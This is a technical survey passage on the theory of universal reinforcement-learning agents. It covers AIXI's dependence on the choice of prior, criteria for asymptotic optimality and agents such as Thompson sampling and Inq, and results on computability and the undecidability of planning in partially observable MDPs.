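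The same construction works with the coins. Their biases are again 0.6 and 0.5, π is "always toss coin 2", and the uniform prior over biases replaces ξ. After w heads in n tosses of coin 2, the agent expects a reward of (w + 1)/(n + 2) per step from tossing it for ever. This estimate starts at 1/2 and can drop to 0.01 no earlier than after 98 tails in a row. The chance that it ever drops that far is about 3 × 10⁻³⁰, so the agent will almost certainly never toss coin 1. It learns the bias of coin 2 to any desired accuracy, so the guarantee about predicting its own rewards holds, but it still earns on average 0.1 less per step than it would by tossing coin 1.

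Leike and Hutter give a similar example with prediction. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and π gets only every third bit right. With the dogmatic prior for π, AIXI also gets a third of the bits right, while guessing at random would get half. More generally, for any computable policy and any margin, there is a universal prior under which AIXI's value is within that margin of the policy's value in every environment. Any Bayesian agent can have the same problem if its class contains environments like ν and nothing restricts their weights.

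### The indifference prior

If the agent cares only about its first m steps, a universal prior can also make every policy equally good. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. Leike and Hutter build a universal machine on which each program starts with a key of m extra bits. Wherever the key has a 1, the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one before passing it to the rest of the program.

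With m = 2 there are four keys, all with the same weight. If the agent plays 0 and then 1, the keys turn its actions into 01, 00, 11 and 10. If it plays 1 twice, the results are 11, 10, 01 and 00, the same four sequences in another order. Observations after the first step may reveal the first bit of the key, but that does not help with the second. The agent's choices don't affect its expected rewards, so every policy is Bayes-optimal and has maximal intelligence.

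This machine is odd because it has no programs of m bits or fewer, and a designer who lengthens the agent's lifetime needs a new machine to get the same result. The dogmatic prior does not need a limited lifetime, but it gives a stronger result with one: for every deterministic policy, there is a universal prior under which only that policy's actions are optimal.

### Every policy is Pareto optimal

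Pareto optimality does not involve weights, so it does not depend on the choice of machine. However, Leike and Hutter give a short proof that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, which means the criterion excludes none.

Suppose some policy σ did at least as well as π in every environment and better in at least one. Then there is a history that both policies can produce, after which they choose different actions while future rewards still carry some weight. We can construct an environment μ that gives exactly the observations and rewards of this history, whatever the agent does. If the agent's next action is the one π would choose, μ then gives reward 1 forever, and otherwise it gives 0 forever.

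The two policies earn the same reward in μ up to that step. Afterwards π earns full reward and σ earns none, so σ does worse than π in μ, which contradicts the assumption. The environment μ is computable even if π is not, because its program only has to store one finite history and one action.

An agent that does nothing is therefore as Pareto optimal as AIXI. Pareto optimality can still distinguish between agents in a smaller class of environments. For example, if coin 1 has the higher bias in every environment, always tossing coin 1 beats always tossing coin 2 in all of them. But Leike and Hutter's μ needs only finitely many internal states, so many smaller classes contain it too.

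### How a change of machine reverses intelligence scores

Legg-Hutter scores do distinguish between policies, but they depend on the choice of universal machine. Suppose AIXI for some machine starts with action a. Let ν be the environment that gives reward 0 forever if the first action is a, and reward 1 forever otherwise. A mixture with weight 0.99 on ν and 0.01 on the original mixture is still universal. Under this new mixture, the original AIXI scores at most 0.01, while every policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99.

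One can also keep the scale fixed and change the agent. An agent that uses the same mixture as AIXI but minimises expected reward gets the lowest possible score. A lookup table of its actions for the first k steps is a computable policy, and for large enough k it scores almost as low. AIXI with the dogmatic prior for this policy also scores almost as low, even though it maximises expected reward under a universal prior. Conversely, under some universal priors, the policy "do nothing" scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

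A small change to the machine can build in such a bias. For the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01, the new machine can run any program of the original one with 7 extra bits. That difference would hardly affect a predictor, but it can determine an agent's actions for the rest of its lifetime.

### Three replies

The obvious reply is that nobody would choose such a machine. A prior based on an ordinary programming language would presumably give no special weight to threats of eternal zero reward for leaving one particular policy. This seems plausible, but proving it would require a definition of which machines are natural. Hutter called finding one the most important open problem about universal prediction, and probably the hardest. Leike and Hutter describe a 2010 attempt by Markus Müller, who imagined moving at random from one universal machine to another, with a higher probability of moving to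 machines that are easy to simulate. Each machine's long-run probability would have measured how natural it is, but the process has no stable long-run distribution.

One could instead require that the chosen machine and some standard machine can simulate each other with short programs, but somebody would still have to choose the standard machine. The requirement also may not exclude much. The dogmatic machine needs 7 extra bits to simulate the original. For the original to simulate the dogmatic machine, the extra program has to describe the original machine, π and ε, and the description of π is very short if π is "do nothing".

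Another reply is to protect the agent while it learns. Before deployment, the designer forces it to try actions it would otherwise avoid, such as tossing coin 1 in the coin example. Under ν every later reward should be 0, so the first heads rules out ν. With a bias of 0.6, ten forced tosses produce at least one heads with probability 0.9999, and the agent then continues with the uniform prior.

This overcomes the particular prior in the example. But suppose that training lasts N steps, and consider an environment in which departing from π brings zero reward forever, but only if the departure comes after step N. Training provides no evidence against this environment, so an agent that starts with enough weight on it will return to π as soon as training ends. For every length of training, there is a universal prior under which training fails in this way. Training also cannot refute the belief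 that some catastrophic action would bring enormous rewards, because no designer would let the agent try it. The designer therefore still has to start from a reasonable prior, though a learning phase makes it safer.

The remaining reply is to accept that optimality depends on the prior, which Hutter calls the "easy way out". On this view, AIXI is optimal relative to its own beliefs, and one cannot ask more of any agent. John Gittins's solution of the bandit problem is also optimal for a given prior. The dogmatic agent then makes no mistake, just as someone who is 99 per cent sure that a step off the path means ruin, and who is doing tolerably well on the path, is right to stay on it.

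This is hard to fault as an account of rational action, but it gives a designer very little guidance. We have seen that over a finite lifetime, any policy that never randomises is the only optimal one for some universal prior. We therefore cannot predict anything about how an agent will behave from knowing only that it is Bayes-optimal for some universal prior. The designer has to base the prior on what they know or are willing to assume about the world, because requiring it to be universal does not provide that information.

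### AIXI as an upper bound

Researchers still use AIXI as the theoretical limit of machine intelligence. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on how AI may develop beyond human level, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) place it at the end of a continuum measured by Legg-Hutter score. They explain that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under the universal prior, although AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment.

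Both statements are true once the machine is fixed. A different machine gives a different scale with a different AIXI at the top, and Leike and Hutter showed that the agent at the top of one scale can be near the bottom of another. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of machine may matter in practice. As a possible remedy, they suggest training an approximate universal predictor on as much data as possible from interesting sources, so that the data would partly determine the prior. They also consider limiting the score to tasks of present and future human interest, or giving such tasks more weight. That may well produce a more useful measure, but it adds a judgement about which environments matter.

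Their report also mentions that AIXI cannot consider a world that contains AIXI, either as itself or as another agent. This limitation arises because AIXI is not computable, so it lies outside its own class of environments.

### Agents that are part of their environment

One way to treat the agent as part of its environment is to have it predict its own actions too. Hutter suggested this in 2009, and Wyeth and Hutter (2025) work out the most direct version, which they call joint AIXI, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Joint AIXI applies the universal distribution to the whole sequence of actions, observations and rewards.

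They test it in a very simple environment, where the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives the same number as its reward. Ordinary AIXI learns to predict these rewards whatever actions it takes. For some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI gives to the correct reward falls below some fixed level less than 1 infinitely often. This failure is closely related to a puzzle Hutter posed in 2009, about a sequence in which every second bit repeats the one before and the other bits follow no computable pattern. The universal distribution can fail to learn this repetition, even though a child would soon notice it.

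The failure arises partly because the universal distribution reserves some probability for the sequence ending, so its probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. Wyeth and Hutter show that if one rescales them to add up to 1, joint AIXI learns to predict every deterministic environment in the class, whatever the actions. Whether this extends to stochastic environments is an open question. The failure also requires actions chosen to defeat the learner. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and may never produce such a sequence, so nobody knows whether it would behave well in practice.

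*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses *reflective oracles*, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs which may themselves consult the device. An agent with access to such an oracle can have a class of possible universes that includes some containing itself and others like it. The paper suggests these agents as a possible gold standard for learning among other agents. Their prior favours simple universes, so somebody still has to choose the machine that defines simplicity.

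Their agents also treat their own actions as evidence about what similar agents will do, which can change which action is best. Suppose two identical copies of an agent each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If they choose differently, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. The agent is certain that the copies will choose alike, and thinks cooperation and defection are equally likely. If it treats the other copy's choice as independent of its own, defecting has an expected payoff of (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 and cooperating (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5. If it treats its own choice as evidence, cooperating has an expected payoff of 3 and defecting 1. Both calculations use the same probabilities, so even a complete set of beliefs does not determine the best action without a rule for whether the agent's own choice counts as evidence.

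## Can a learning agent at least become optimal in the limit?

A learner cannot act optimally from the first step, because it does not yet know which environment it is in, but it might do so eventually. Suppose an agent has reached step t in an environment μ. Let V*ₜ be the highest value that any policy could still obtain, given the history so far, and let Vₜ be the value of the agent's own policy from that step on. Each value is again a discounted sum divided by the total weight of the remaining steps, so it lies between 0 and 1. The difference

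dₜ = V*ₜ − Vₜ

is the agent's *gap* at step t. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* in a class of environments if its gap tends to zero in every one of them.

This definition doesn't need a prior. The agent has to succeed in each environment separately, so nobody has to decide how to weight the environments. This is the standard's main attraction, given the problems with dogmatic priors.

### How many mistakes each version allows

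The gap may depend on chance, and a random quantity can tend to zero in several ways. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines a strong and a weak version of the standard. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) uses another, optimality in mean. A mistake here means a step at which the gap exceeds some fixed size, such as 0.01.

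| Version | Condition in every environment of the class | Mistakes allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | dₜ → 0 with probability 1 | finitely many |
| Weak | (d₁ + … + dₜ)/t → 0 with probability 1 | infinitely many, if their share of all steps goes to zero |
| In mean | expected value of dₜ → 0 | infinitely many, if the probability of one at step t goes to zero |

The strong version implies the other two, but neither of those implies the other. Suppose two coins have biases 0.6 and 0.5, and γ is 0.99. An agent that tosses coin 2 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and coin 1 at all other steps, has a gap of at least 0.001 whenever it tosses coin 2. It meets the weak condition but not the condition in mean. Suppose instead that, for each n, an agent has probability 1/n of tossing only coin 2 from step 2ⁿ to step 2ⁿ⁺¹. The probability of being in such a stretch goes to zero, so this agent meets the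 condition in mean. But 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … is infinite, so these stretches keep occurring, and by the end of each one the agent has tossed coin 2 on at least half of all steps so far, so it fails the weak condition.

### A reward the agent has stopped looking for

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in all computable environments, even if those environments are deterministic too. Their argument works for any computable discount function. The version below uses γ = 0.99.

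There are two actions, up and down. In environment μ, up always gives a reward of 1/2 and down always gives 0, so the best value is 1/2. If a deterministic policy π is strongly optimal in μ, there is a step T after which it never goes down 29 times in a row. The next 29 steps carry about a quarter of the weight, so at the start of such a run the agent's value is at most about 3/8, which is 1/8 below the best. If this happened infinitely often, the gap would not tend to zero, as strong optimality requires.

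Now let environment ν be the same as μ, except that once the agent has gone down 29 times in a row after step T, every further move down gives a reward of 1. Since π is deterministic and the two environments look the same until such a run, an agent following π takes the same actions in ν as in μ and never makes the run. It gets at most 1/2 per step. If it switched to always going down, it would get nothing for 29 steps and 1 at every step after that, a value of about 3/4. The gap therefore stays at about 1/4 or more forever, so π is not strongly optimal in ν.

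A program for ν only has to store T and count to 29, so ν is computable even if π is not, and even if nobody can find T. The same theorem shows that no computable deterministic policy is even weakly optimal.

### When the horizon grows with age

With a constant γ, the agent looks equally far ahead at every age. Lattimore and Hutter also consider an agent that weights the reward at step k by 1/(k(k + 1)). The weights from step t onwards sum to 1/t, so half of the remaining weight lies on the next t steps. The table shows how many steps ahead carry 99 per cent of the remaining weight under this and two other ways of discounting.

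| Weight of the reward at step k | At step 1,000 | At step 1,000,000 | Can a deterministic policy be weakly optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99ᵏ | 459 | 459 | yes |
| e^(−√k)/√k | about 310 | about 9,200 | yes |
| 1/(k(k + 1)) | 99,000 | 99,000,000 | no |

To see why the last one fails, let down pay 1/4 in μ, and let the reward of 1 in ν come only after a run of downs from some step t to step 2t. If the agent makes such runs infinitely often, each run takes up half of its steps so far by the time it ends. The agent's average gap in μ at that point is at least 1/64, so it is not weakly optimal there. If the agent stops making such runs, it never finds the reward in ν. Always going down would be worth at least 5/8 in ν, while the agent gets at most 1/2.

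With a constant γ, the agent can avoid this dilemma. It can make its 29-step runs less and less often without ever stopping, so that the average loss from them goes to zero.

### Why AIXI stops exploring

Hutter conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010, in *Optimality issues of universal greedy agents with static priors*, and extended the result to other fixed priors. The proof Leike gives uses an environment μ in which staying put gives a reward of 1/2 at every step. The agent can also start an excursion, which gives no reward for almost all of the agent's effective horizon. An excursion that starts at step t has a value of at most 1/t.

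Suppose AIXI left infinitely often. Its forecasts of its own rewards become accurate in the long run, so when it leaves at a late step, the value it expects must be close to zero. But since μ is deterministic and true, no observation can count against it, and its weight never falls below the initial weight w(μ). Staying put forever has value 1/2 under μ, so AIXI can always expect at least w(μ)/2 from staying. If w(μ) is 0.001, this is 0.0005, while leaving after step 10,000 has a value of at most 0.0001. AIXI therefore cannot keep leaving and also predict its rewards accurately, so it leaves only finitely many times.

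Another environment could match μ until then, but give a reward of 1 forever if the agent sets out at any later step. AIXI never discovers this change. Its gap is 1/2 at every later step, so it fails all three versions of the standard.

Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". It applies to every prior that gives all computable environments some weight, so it is more general than the result about dogmatic priors, which requires a bad prior. Bayes-optimal agents can do better in narrower classes of environments. Hutter showed that they are strongly optimal in MDPs with finitely many states, if the agent can always get from any state to any other and its effective horizon grows without limit. Exploring such an MDP from scratch takes a fixed number of steps, which become a shrinking fraction of the horizon.

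### Agents that succeed

*Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) starts from a finite list of possible environments. If these are deterministic, the agent picks the one with the highest achievable value among those that fit the history. It follows the best policy for that environment until an observation rules that environment out, then picks again. Each such observation removes at least one environment from the list, so this can happen only finitely many times. After the last time, the agent receives the full value it expected from its chosen environment. That value is at least as high as the best achievable in the true environment, so the agent acts optimally at every step from then on.

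Sunehag and Hutter also bound the number of mistakes. For N deterministic environments, the gap exceeds ε on at most N · ln(1/ε)/(1 − γ) steps. With ten environments, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, that is about 4,600 steps. If the environments are stochastic, a single observation may not rule one out, so the agent drops an environment once the history is much less likely under it than under the best candidate. The agent then has a small chance of dropping the true environment.

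Optimism fails with an infinite list. The hidden-reward example has a different ν for every T. An optimistic agent that has gone down 29 times without finding the reward can always believe in a slightly later T, so it goes down for ever and earns nothing in μ.

For infinite classes, Lattimore and Hutter constructed an agent that explores in random bursts. Outside the bursts, it acts as if the first deterministic environment on its list that fits the history were the true one. At each step k, it has probability 1/k of starting a burst of about log k random actions. Bursts take up only about 100 of its first million steps. They eventually become longer than the effective horizon, and each then has at least some fixed chance of matching the best sequence of actions. Since the bursts never stop, one of them will eventually rule out any model that too often leads to poor decisions. With a constant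 γ, the agent is weakly optimal with probability 1 in every deterministic computable environment.

Lattimore's *BayesExp*, from 2013, also works in stochastic environments. In Leike's description, the agent decides when to explore by calculating how much information it could expect to gain about the true environment over one effective horizon. In the earlier example of the two rigged coins, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on cases A and B, the agent's uncertainty is 0.88 bits, and a single toss removes all of it. If the expected gain is above a threshold, BayesExp follows the most informative plan for a whole effective horizon. Otherwise it takes one Bayes-optimal step. The threshold falls slowly towards zero, but the agent starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it explores less and less often. BayesExp is weakly optimal if the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age.

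*Thompson sampling*, which William Thompson proposed for bandit problems in 1933, needs no separate rule for exploring. The agent draws an environment at random from its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment over one effective horizon, and then draws again. After the four tosses in the earlier table, coin 2 had a one in five chance of being the better coin, so the agent would choose it with that probability.

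Leike and colleagues proved that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean for any countable class of environments and any discount function. Leike explains the idea by sorting the environments the agent might draw into three groups. Good environments have a best policy that is also nearly optimal in the true environment. Others overestimate the reward, and lose weight when the agent draws them and earns less than expected. The rest underestimate the reward, and lose weight when the agent draws a good environment and earns more than they predicted. The true environment never loses all its weight, so the agent always has some chance of drawing a good one. This argument works for deterministic environments, and the proof for stochastic ones uses other methods.

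Thompson sampling also overcomes the dogmatic prior from the coin example. About one in a hundred of its draws is a hypothesis without the threat that leaving coin 2 brings zero reward forever. In roughly half of those draws it tosses coin 1, and the first heads disproves the threat.

### How a randomising agent escapes the theorem

Until 2019, it was not known whether any agent could be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Cohen, Catt and Hutter then proved in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) that their agent *Inq* achieves this with probability 1 if its effective horizon is bounded, as it is when the discount factor γ is constant.

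This does not contradict Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, which covers only deterministic policies, because Inq randomises. If the gap in μ vanishes, a deterministic policy must eventually stop making runs of 29 downs. For a randomising policy, only the probability of starting and completing such a run has to tend to zero, so the runs can still happen infinitely often.

For example, suppose an agent goes down at step t with probability t^(−1/29), independently each time, until it sees a reward of 1, after which it always goes down. In μ this probability tends to zero, and so does the gap. But a run of 29 downs around step t has a probability of about 1/t. Summed over successive blocks of 29 steps, these probabilities add up to infinity, so with probability 1 such runs keep occurring. In ν the agent therefore finds the reward, whatever T is. However, it learns extremely slowly. In μ it still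 goes down with probability 1/2 at step 537 million, and the probability does not fall to 1/100 until step 10⁵⁸.

Randomising is not enough for strong optimality if the agent commits to what it has drawn. Leike and colleagues show this for Thompson sampling with an environment where staying gives a reward of 1/2 and a larger reward might follow two unrewarded steps. After one of those steps, the optimal action in the true environment is to turn back, but Thompson sampling carries on because it has committed to the policy for the environment it drew. Each time, its value falls short of the optimal value by at least (γ − γ²)/2, or about 0.005 when γ is 0.99. This happens infinitely often, so Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal. Leike and colleagues left open whether it is weakly optimal. Cohen and colleagues later described it as weakly optimal and cited the paper by Leike and colleagues,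 but the theorem in that paper is about optimality in mean.

At every step, Inq decides anew whether to explore. It considers "expeditions" of every length m, each of them the m-step plan from which it expects to learn the most. It takes the next action of an expedition with a probability proportional to the information it expects to gain from that expedition, up to a maximum of 1/(m²(m + 1)). If it chooses no expedition, it takes the Bayes-optimal action. To complete a three-step expedition, Inq has to choose it three times in a row, which has a probability of at most (1/36)³, or about 1 in 47,000.

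Like BayesExp, Inq starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so its total probability of exploring tends to zero. If an expedition stayed informative, Inq would keep completing it from time to time and learning from it. Its predictions therefore become accurate for every plan of a given length, which is enough for strong optimality if the horizon is bounded. If the horizon keeps growing, the agent needs accurate predictions for longer and longer plans. Cohen and colleagues suspected that strong optimality is impossible in that case, but left the question open.

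Simpler ways of randomising can fail. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, point to environments whose important features can be observed only at very rare moments. Suppose going up gives a reward of 1/2 and going down gives 0, but going down at step 2, 4, 8, 16 or another power of two unlocks a reward of 1 at every later step. An agent that goes down at step t with probability 1/t will do so infinitely often, but it has a 29 per cent chance of never doing so at a power of two. Inq is more likely to explore at those steps because it expects to learn more from them.

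In the 2019 paper's experiments, simplified versions of Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling searched a grid for a cell that gave a reward three times out of four. All three did about equally well on a 10 × 10 grid, but Thompson sampling did worse than the other two on a 20 × 20 grid. Inq did about as well as BayesExp on both grids, despite its stronger guarantee.

### What the limit leaves out

All three versions ignore any finite part of the history, so an agent that does nothing for its first billion steps and then starts Thompson sampling is still asymptotically optimal in mean. For general classes of environments, no rate is known at which the gap shrinks, and Leike thinks such a rate is probably impossible without further assumptions. The hidden reward shows why, since T can be arbitrarily late.

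The reward an agent loses while learning can be large compared with what it gains. Leike and colleagues give an example, to which we add numbers. One slot machine always pays 0.999. Of a hundred others, one always pays 1 and the rest pay nothing, but the agent does not know which one pays. When γ is 0.99, the Bayes-optimal agent stays with the first machine. Thompson sampling tries about fifty worthless machines on average before it finds the best one, which then earns it an extra 0.001 per step. Even if each failure takes only one step, the agent needs about 50,000 steps to make up the loss.

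An agent can also pass the weak test while forever earning far less than it could. In the environment where only the powers of two matter, an agent that always goes up earns 1/2 per step, although it could have unlocked 1 per step. With γ = 0.99, its gap is large only when the next opportunity is near, and the opportunities become ever rarer. Its average gap is below 0.001 after a million steps and tends to zero. The test covers the infinite future, but it measures the agent's performance at each step by a discounted sum in which rewards more than a few hundred steps ahead hardly count. Leike and colleagues describe a tension between these two ways of treating time. They also show that optimality in mean keeps regret sublinear if the agent can recover from its mistakes and the discount function meets some conditions.

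The gap also compares the agent only with policies that start from its current position, so an agent that has ruined its own prospects can still count as optimal.

Leike nevertheless concludes that asymptotic optimality is the only criterion for the general problem that is neither trivial nor dependent on a prior. He also rules out sublinear regret, because no agent can guarantee it in every environment. BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq do use priors, but a bad prior can only delay their success. The designer still has to choose a class of environments and a discount function, and as we have seen, the discount function can decide whether any agent can meet the criterion. Leike himself considers it an open question what makes a good criterion.

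In their 2020 paper, Cohen and colleagues argue against aiming for asymptotic optimality, because the exploration it requires can destroy the agent in a dangerous environment. They propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor and defers to the mentor less and less often. They prove that this agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, which is again a guarantee about the limit.

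## Can the ideal be computed, or recognised once it is reached?

No computer can run Thompson sampling, BayesExp or Inq exactly over the class of all computable environments. The obstacle is general, because for any program that chooses actions, there is a computable environment in which it keeps failing.

### An environment built against the agent

Suppose there are two actions and a program computes a policy π. Lattimore and Hutter define an environment μ that runs the same program on the history so far and gives a reward of 1 if the agent's action differs from the program's choice, and 0 otherwise. Since π is computable, μ is too. An agent that follows π gets 0 at every step. At any step it could switch to doing the opposite of what π chooses and get 1 at every step from then on, so its gap is always 1, whatever the discount function.

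For example, let π start with coin 1, keep tossing a coin as long as it lands heads, and switch after tails. In μ, this policy tosses coins 1, 2, 1, 2 and so on, and gets tails every time. An agent that tosses coins 2, 1, 2, 1 and so on gets heads every time.

Lattimore and Hutter's proof covers only deterministic policies, but a small change extends it to programs that randomise. The environment μ calculates the probability that the program will take each action, then rewards the less likely one. For example, if the program tosses coin 1 with probability 0.7, coin 2 lands heads. When the two probabilities are too close to tell apart, μ can reward either action. The agent earns on average no more than about 1/2 per step, although 1 was available. Randomising allowed Inq to be strongly optimal, but it does not make a computable agent even weakly optimal in all computable environments.

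This environment is contrived, since it contains a copy of the agent and needs at least as much computing power. The argument does not rule out a program that does well in a narrower class of environments, such as the optimistic agent with its finite list. But a designer has to choose between a computable agent and a guarantee for every computable environment.

### How far out of reach is AIXI?

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses a similar environment to prove that no program computes AIXI, whichever universal machine defines it. Suppose a program did, and let μ be an environment that gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent acts as AIXI would, and a reward of 1 forever after it first acts differently. This μ would be computable, so AIXI would give it some weight, say one in a million.

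As in the proof that AIXI stops exploring, its forecasts become accurate while the weight of the true environment, μ, never falls. AIXI earns nothing in μ, so the value it expects must eventually drop below one in a million. But any departure has value 1 under μ, so AIXI could expect at least one in a million from departing. This contradicts the assumption that its own action was optimal.

Some uncomputable problems are harder than others. To find out whether a program ever halts, one can run it, answer "no" while it is running, and change the answer to "yes" if it halts. The answer changes at most once and is right in the end, but as long as it is "no", nobody knows whether it is final. A quantity is *limit computable* if some program produces a sequence of guesses that converges to it. Determining whether a program halts on every input is harder, and no program's guesses converge to the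 right answer in all cases. Each further level of difficulty corresponds to giving the guessing program a device that solves the halting problem for the level below.

Leike and Hutter argue that any ideal for a perfect agent must be limit computable, because ordinary computers cannot even approximate anything harder. Their results depend on whether the designer wants an optimal policy or one whose value is always within a small ε of the optimum.

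| Agent | Optimal policy | Policy within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal agent for a known, computable environment that never ends | limit computable | computable |
| AIXI, counting every reward it receives | at most one level above limit computable | limit computable |
| AIXI as Hutter first defined it for an infinite horizon | at most two levels above limit computable | for some universal machines, one level above limit computable |

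Ties explain the difference between the two columns. To follow an optimal policy, an agent needs to know which action has the highest value. If two values agree to a billion digits, they may be equal or may differ in the next digit, and calculating more digits may never settle which. An agent that accepts a small loss can stop calculating and take either action. The losses from each step can add up over the effective horizon, so to keep the total below 0.01 when γ = 0.99, the agent must calculate each value to within 0.00005.

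In a known, computable environment, an ordinary program can do this by ignoring everything more than 986 steps ahead. But with two possible actions and two possible observations at each step, there are more than 10⁵⁹³ histories of that length, so a computable method isn't necessarily practical.

AIXI's original definition is harder to compute because its class contains environments that may end, and the definition counts only the rewards in histories that go on forever. In an example from Leike and Hutter, one action brings a reward of 1 and ends the environment, while the other brings a tiny reward and the environment continues forever with no further reward. The original AIXI takes the tiny reward, but an agent that counts every reward received before the end takes the reward of 1. This agent's value is also easier to approximate, because looking further ahead can only add to the total.

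For at least some universal machines, no program that always halts can compute even this corrected AIXI. Leike and Hutter construct such a machine, which gives a large weight to an environment where the observations at some point encode the number of a program. The agent then has two actions. One gives a reward of 1/2 forever. The other gives a reward of 1 forever if the encoded program halts, and otherwise the environment ends. The values of the two actions differ by at least 1/8, so an agent within 1/9 of the optimum has to choose according to whether the program halts, and computing its policy would solve the halting problem.

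### What a limit-computable ideal offers a designer

A limit-computable policy comes with an anytime algorithm, which the designer can stop at any point to use its current answer. If the algorithm has run for long enough, that answer is nearly right. Leike and Hutter also show that ε can shrink towards zero as the agent gets older, so almost nothing is lost in the long run. Leike constructs a limit-computable version of BayesExp that is still weakly asymptotically optimal.

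However, nobody knows how long the algorithm must run. An agent in use has to act by some deadline, and setting one, such as an hour of computing per action, turns the anytime algorithm into an ordinary program. The environment built against that program gives it no reward. A longer deadline gives a different program, which has its own such environment. A designer can still use the ideal to see in which direction more computing should take the agent, but the ideal gives no guarantee for any agent that can actually be run.

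### Planning when the state is hidden

Similar difficulties arise without AIXI's enormous class of environments, even when the designer knows the environment completely and it has only a handful of states. In a *partially observable* MDP (POMDP), the agent receives observations that carry only some information about the current state.

In *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) prove that, for endless interactions, it is *undecidable* whether a given POMDP has a policy whose value exceeds a given threshold. This means that no program answers the question correctly in every case.

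They start with a simpler problem in which the agent observes nothing, so a plan is just a list of actions. The question is whether any list, however long, reaches the goal with probability greater than 1/2. A program can try all lists of one action, then all lists of two, and so on, and it will find a successful list if one exists. If none exists, the search never ends, and no cleverer method avoids this in every case.

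In computer science, this is the emptiness problem for probabilistic finite automata, which are machines that move at random between finitely many states as they read a string of letters. The letters correspond to the agent's actions. Rote (2024), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable*, presents three proofs of undecidability from the literature. He also shows that the problem is undecidable even for a single fixed automaton with 11 states, where only the probabilities of the starting states vary. Six states are enough if each state has a number attached instead of a yes or no.

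His proof relies on a puzzle about tiles, each with one string of letters above another. The aim is to lay tiles side by side, using each as often as one likes, so that both rows read the same. For example, a tile with *a* above *ab*, followed by one with *ba* above *a*, gives *aba* in both rows. No program can decide for every set of tiles whether there is a solution. An automaton can represent the two rows as binary fractions in its probabilities, so that its chance of reaching the goal depends on whether the fractions are equal.

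The length of the interaction greatly affects how hard the ideal is to compute. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) studied MDPs with visible states under three criteria, as well as MDPs with hidden states (POMDPs). They left open how hard POMDPs are when the interaction is endless, a question Madani and colleagues settled. The table combines the two sets of results.

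| Interaction and criterion | Agent sees the state | State is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of steps | polynomial time | decidable, but PSPACE-complete |
| Endless, discounted sum | polynomial time | undecidable |
| Endless, average reward | polynomial time | undecidable, even approximately |
| Endless, undiscounted total reward | outside the 1987 results | undecidable, even approximately |
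| Endless, staying out of a bad state | outside the 1987 results | undecidable |

"Polynomial time" means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis add that using many processors probably can't speed up the computation much. A PSPACE-complete problem needs only a moderate amount of memory, but every known method takes exponentially long in the worst case. Looking only for policies with a short description doesn't make planning easy either. According to *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies*, even calculating the expected reward of such a policy over a finite number of steps is hard.

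For discounted sums, only the exact threshold question is undecidable. A designer can still calculate the best value to any accuracy by ignoring the distant future, as described above for a known environment. But if the best value exactly equals the threshold, no approximation can rule out that it is slightly higher.

This doesn't work for average reward, which depends entirely on the distant future. When states are hidden, no general method can approximate the value of the best policy, though some further assumptions make this possible. *Ergodic Unobservable MDPs* (Chatterjee, Lurie and colleagues, 2024) identifies a class of MDPs without observations in which, roughly, the effect of the distant past on the current state fades. A program can approximate the best average reward for every MDP in this class.

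### An optimal policy that no data can certify

Now suppose that computation is no obstacle and that the agent sees every state but has to learn the rewards from experience. Boone and Tuynman study whether such an agent can find out that it has reached an optimal policy. They consider *communicating* MDPs with finitely many states, in which the agent can get from every state to every other.

Their main example, which also underlies the earlier comparison of streams E and L, has two states and one unknown number θ close to zero. In state 1, staying gives an average reward of 2, and moving to state 2 gives 0. In state 2, staying gives 2 + θ, and moving to state 1 gives 3. Each reward has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The agent should settle in state 2 if θ is positive and in state 1 if θ is negative. If θ is exactly zero, the long-run averages are the same, but an agent that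 settles in state 1 collects 1 or 2 more in total, depending on where it starts.

An agent that picks the best policy for its current estimate of θ does badly when θ is zero. The estimate is slightly too high about half the time, and the agent then recommends settling in state 2. More data brings the estimate closer to zero but doesn't make this mistake less frequent.

Boone and Tuynman's algorithm, *HOPE*, treats two policies as tied if they differ by less than a tolerance of t^(−1/4) at step t, and then compares them on the next criterion. HOPE acts at random and only recommends a policy. In the example, it observes the unknown reward on about a quarter of its steps. Between step 10,000 and step 100 million, the tolerance falls from 0.1 to 0.01, and the typical error in θ falls from 0.02 to 0.0002. Because the error shrinks faster than the tolerance, HOPE almost always recognises the tie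 if θ is zero, and recommends state 1. If θ is 0.05, the tolerance falls below it at around step 160,000, and HOPE then switches its recommendation to state 2.

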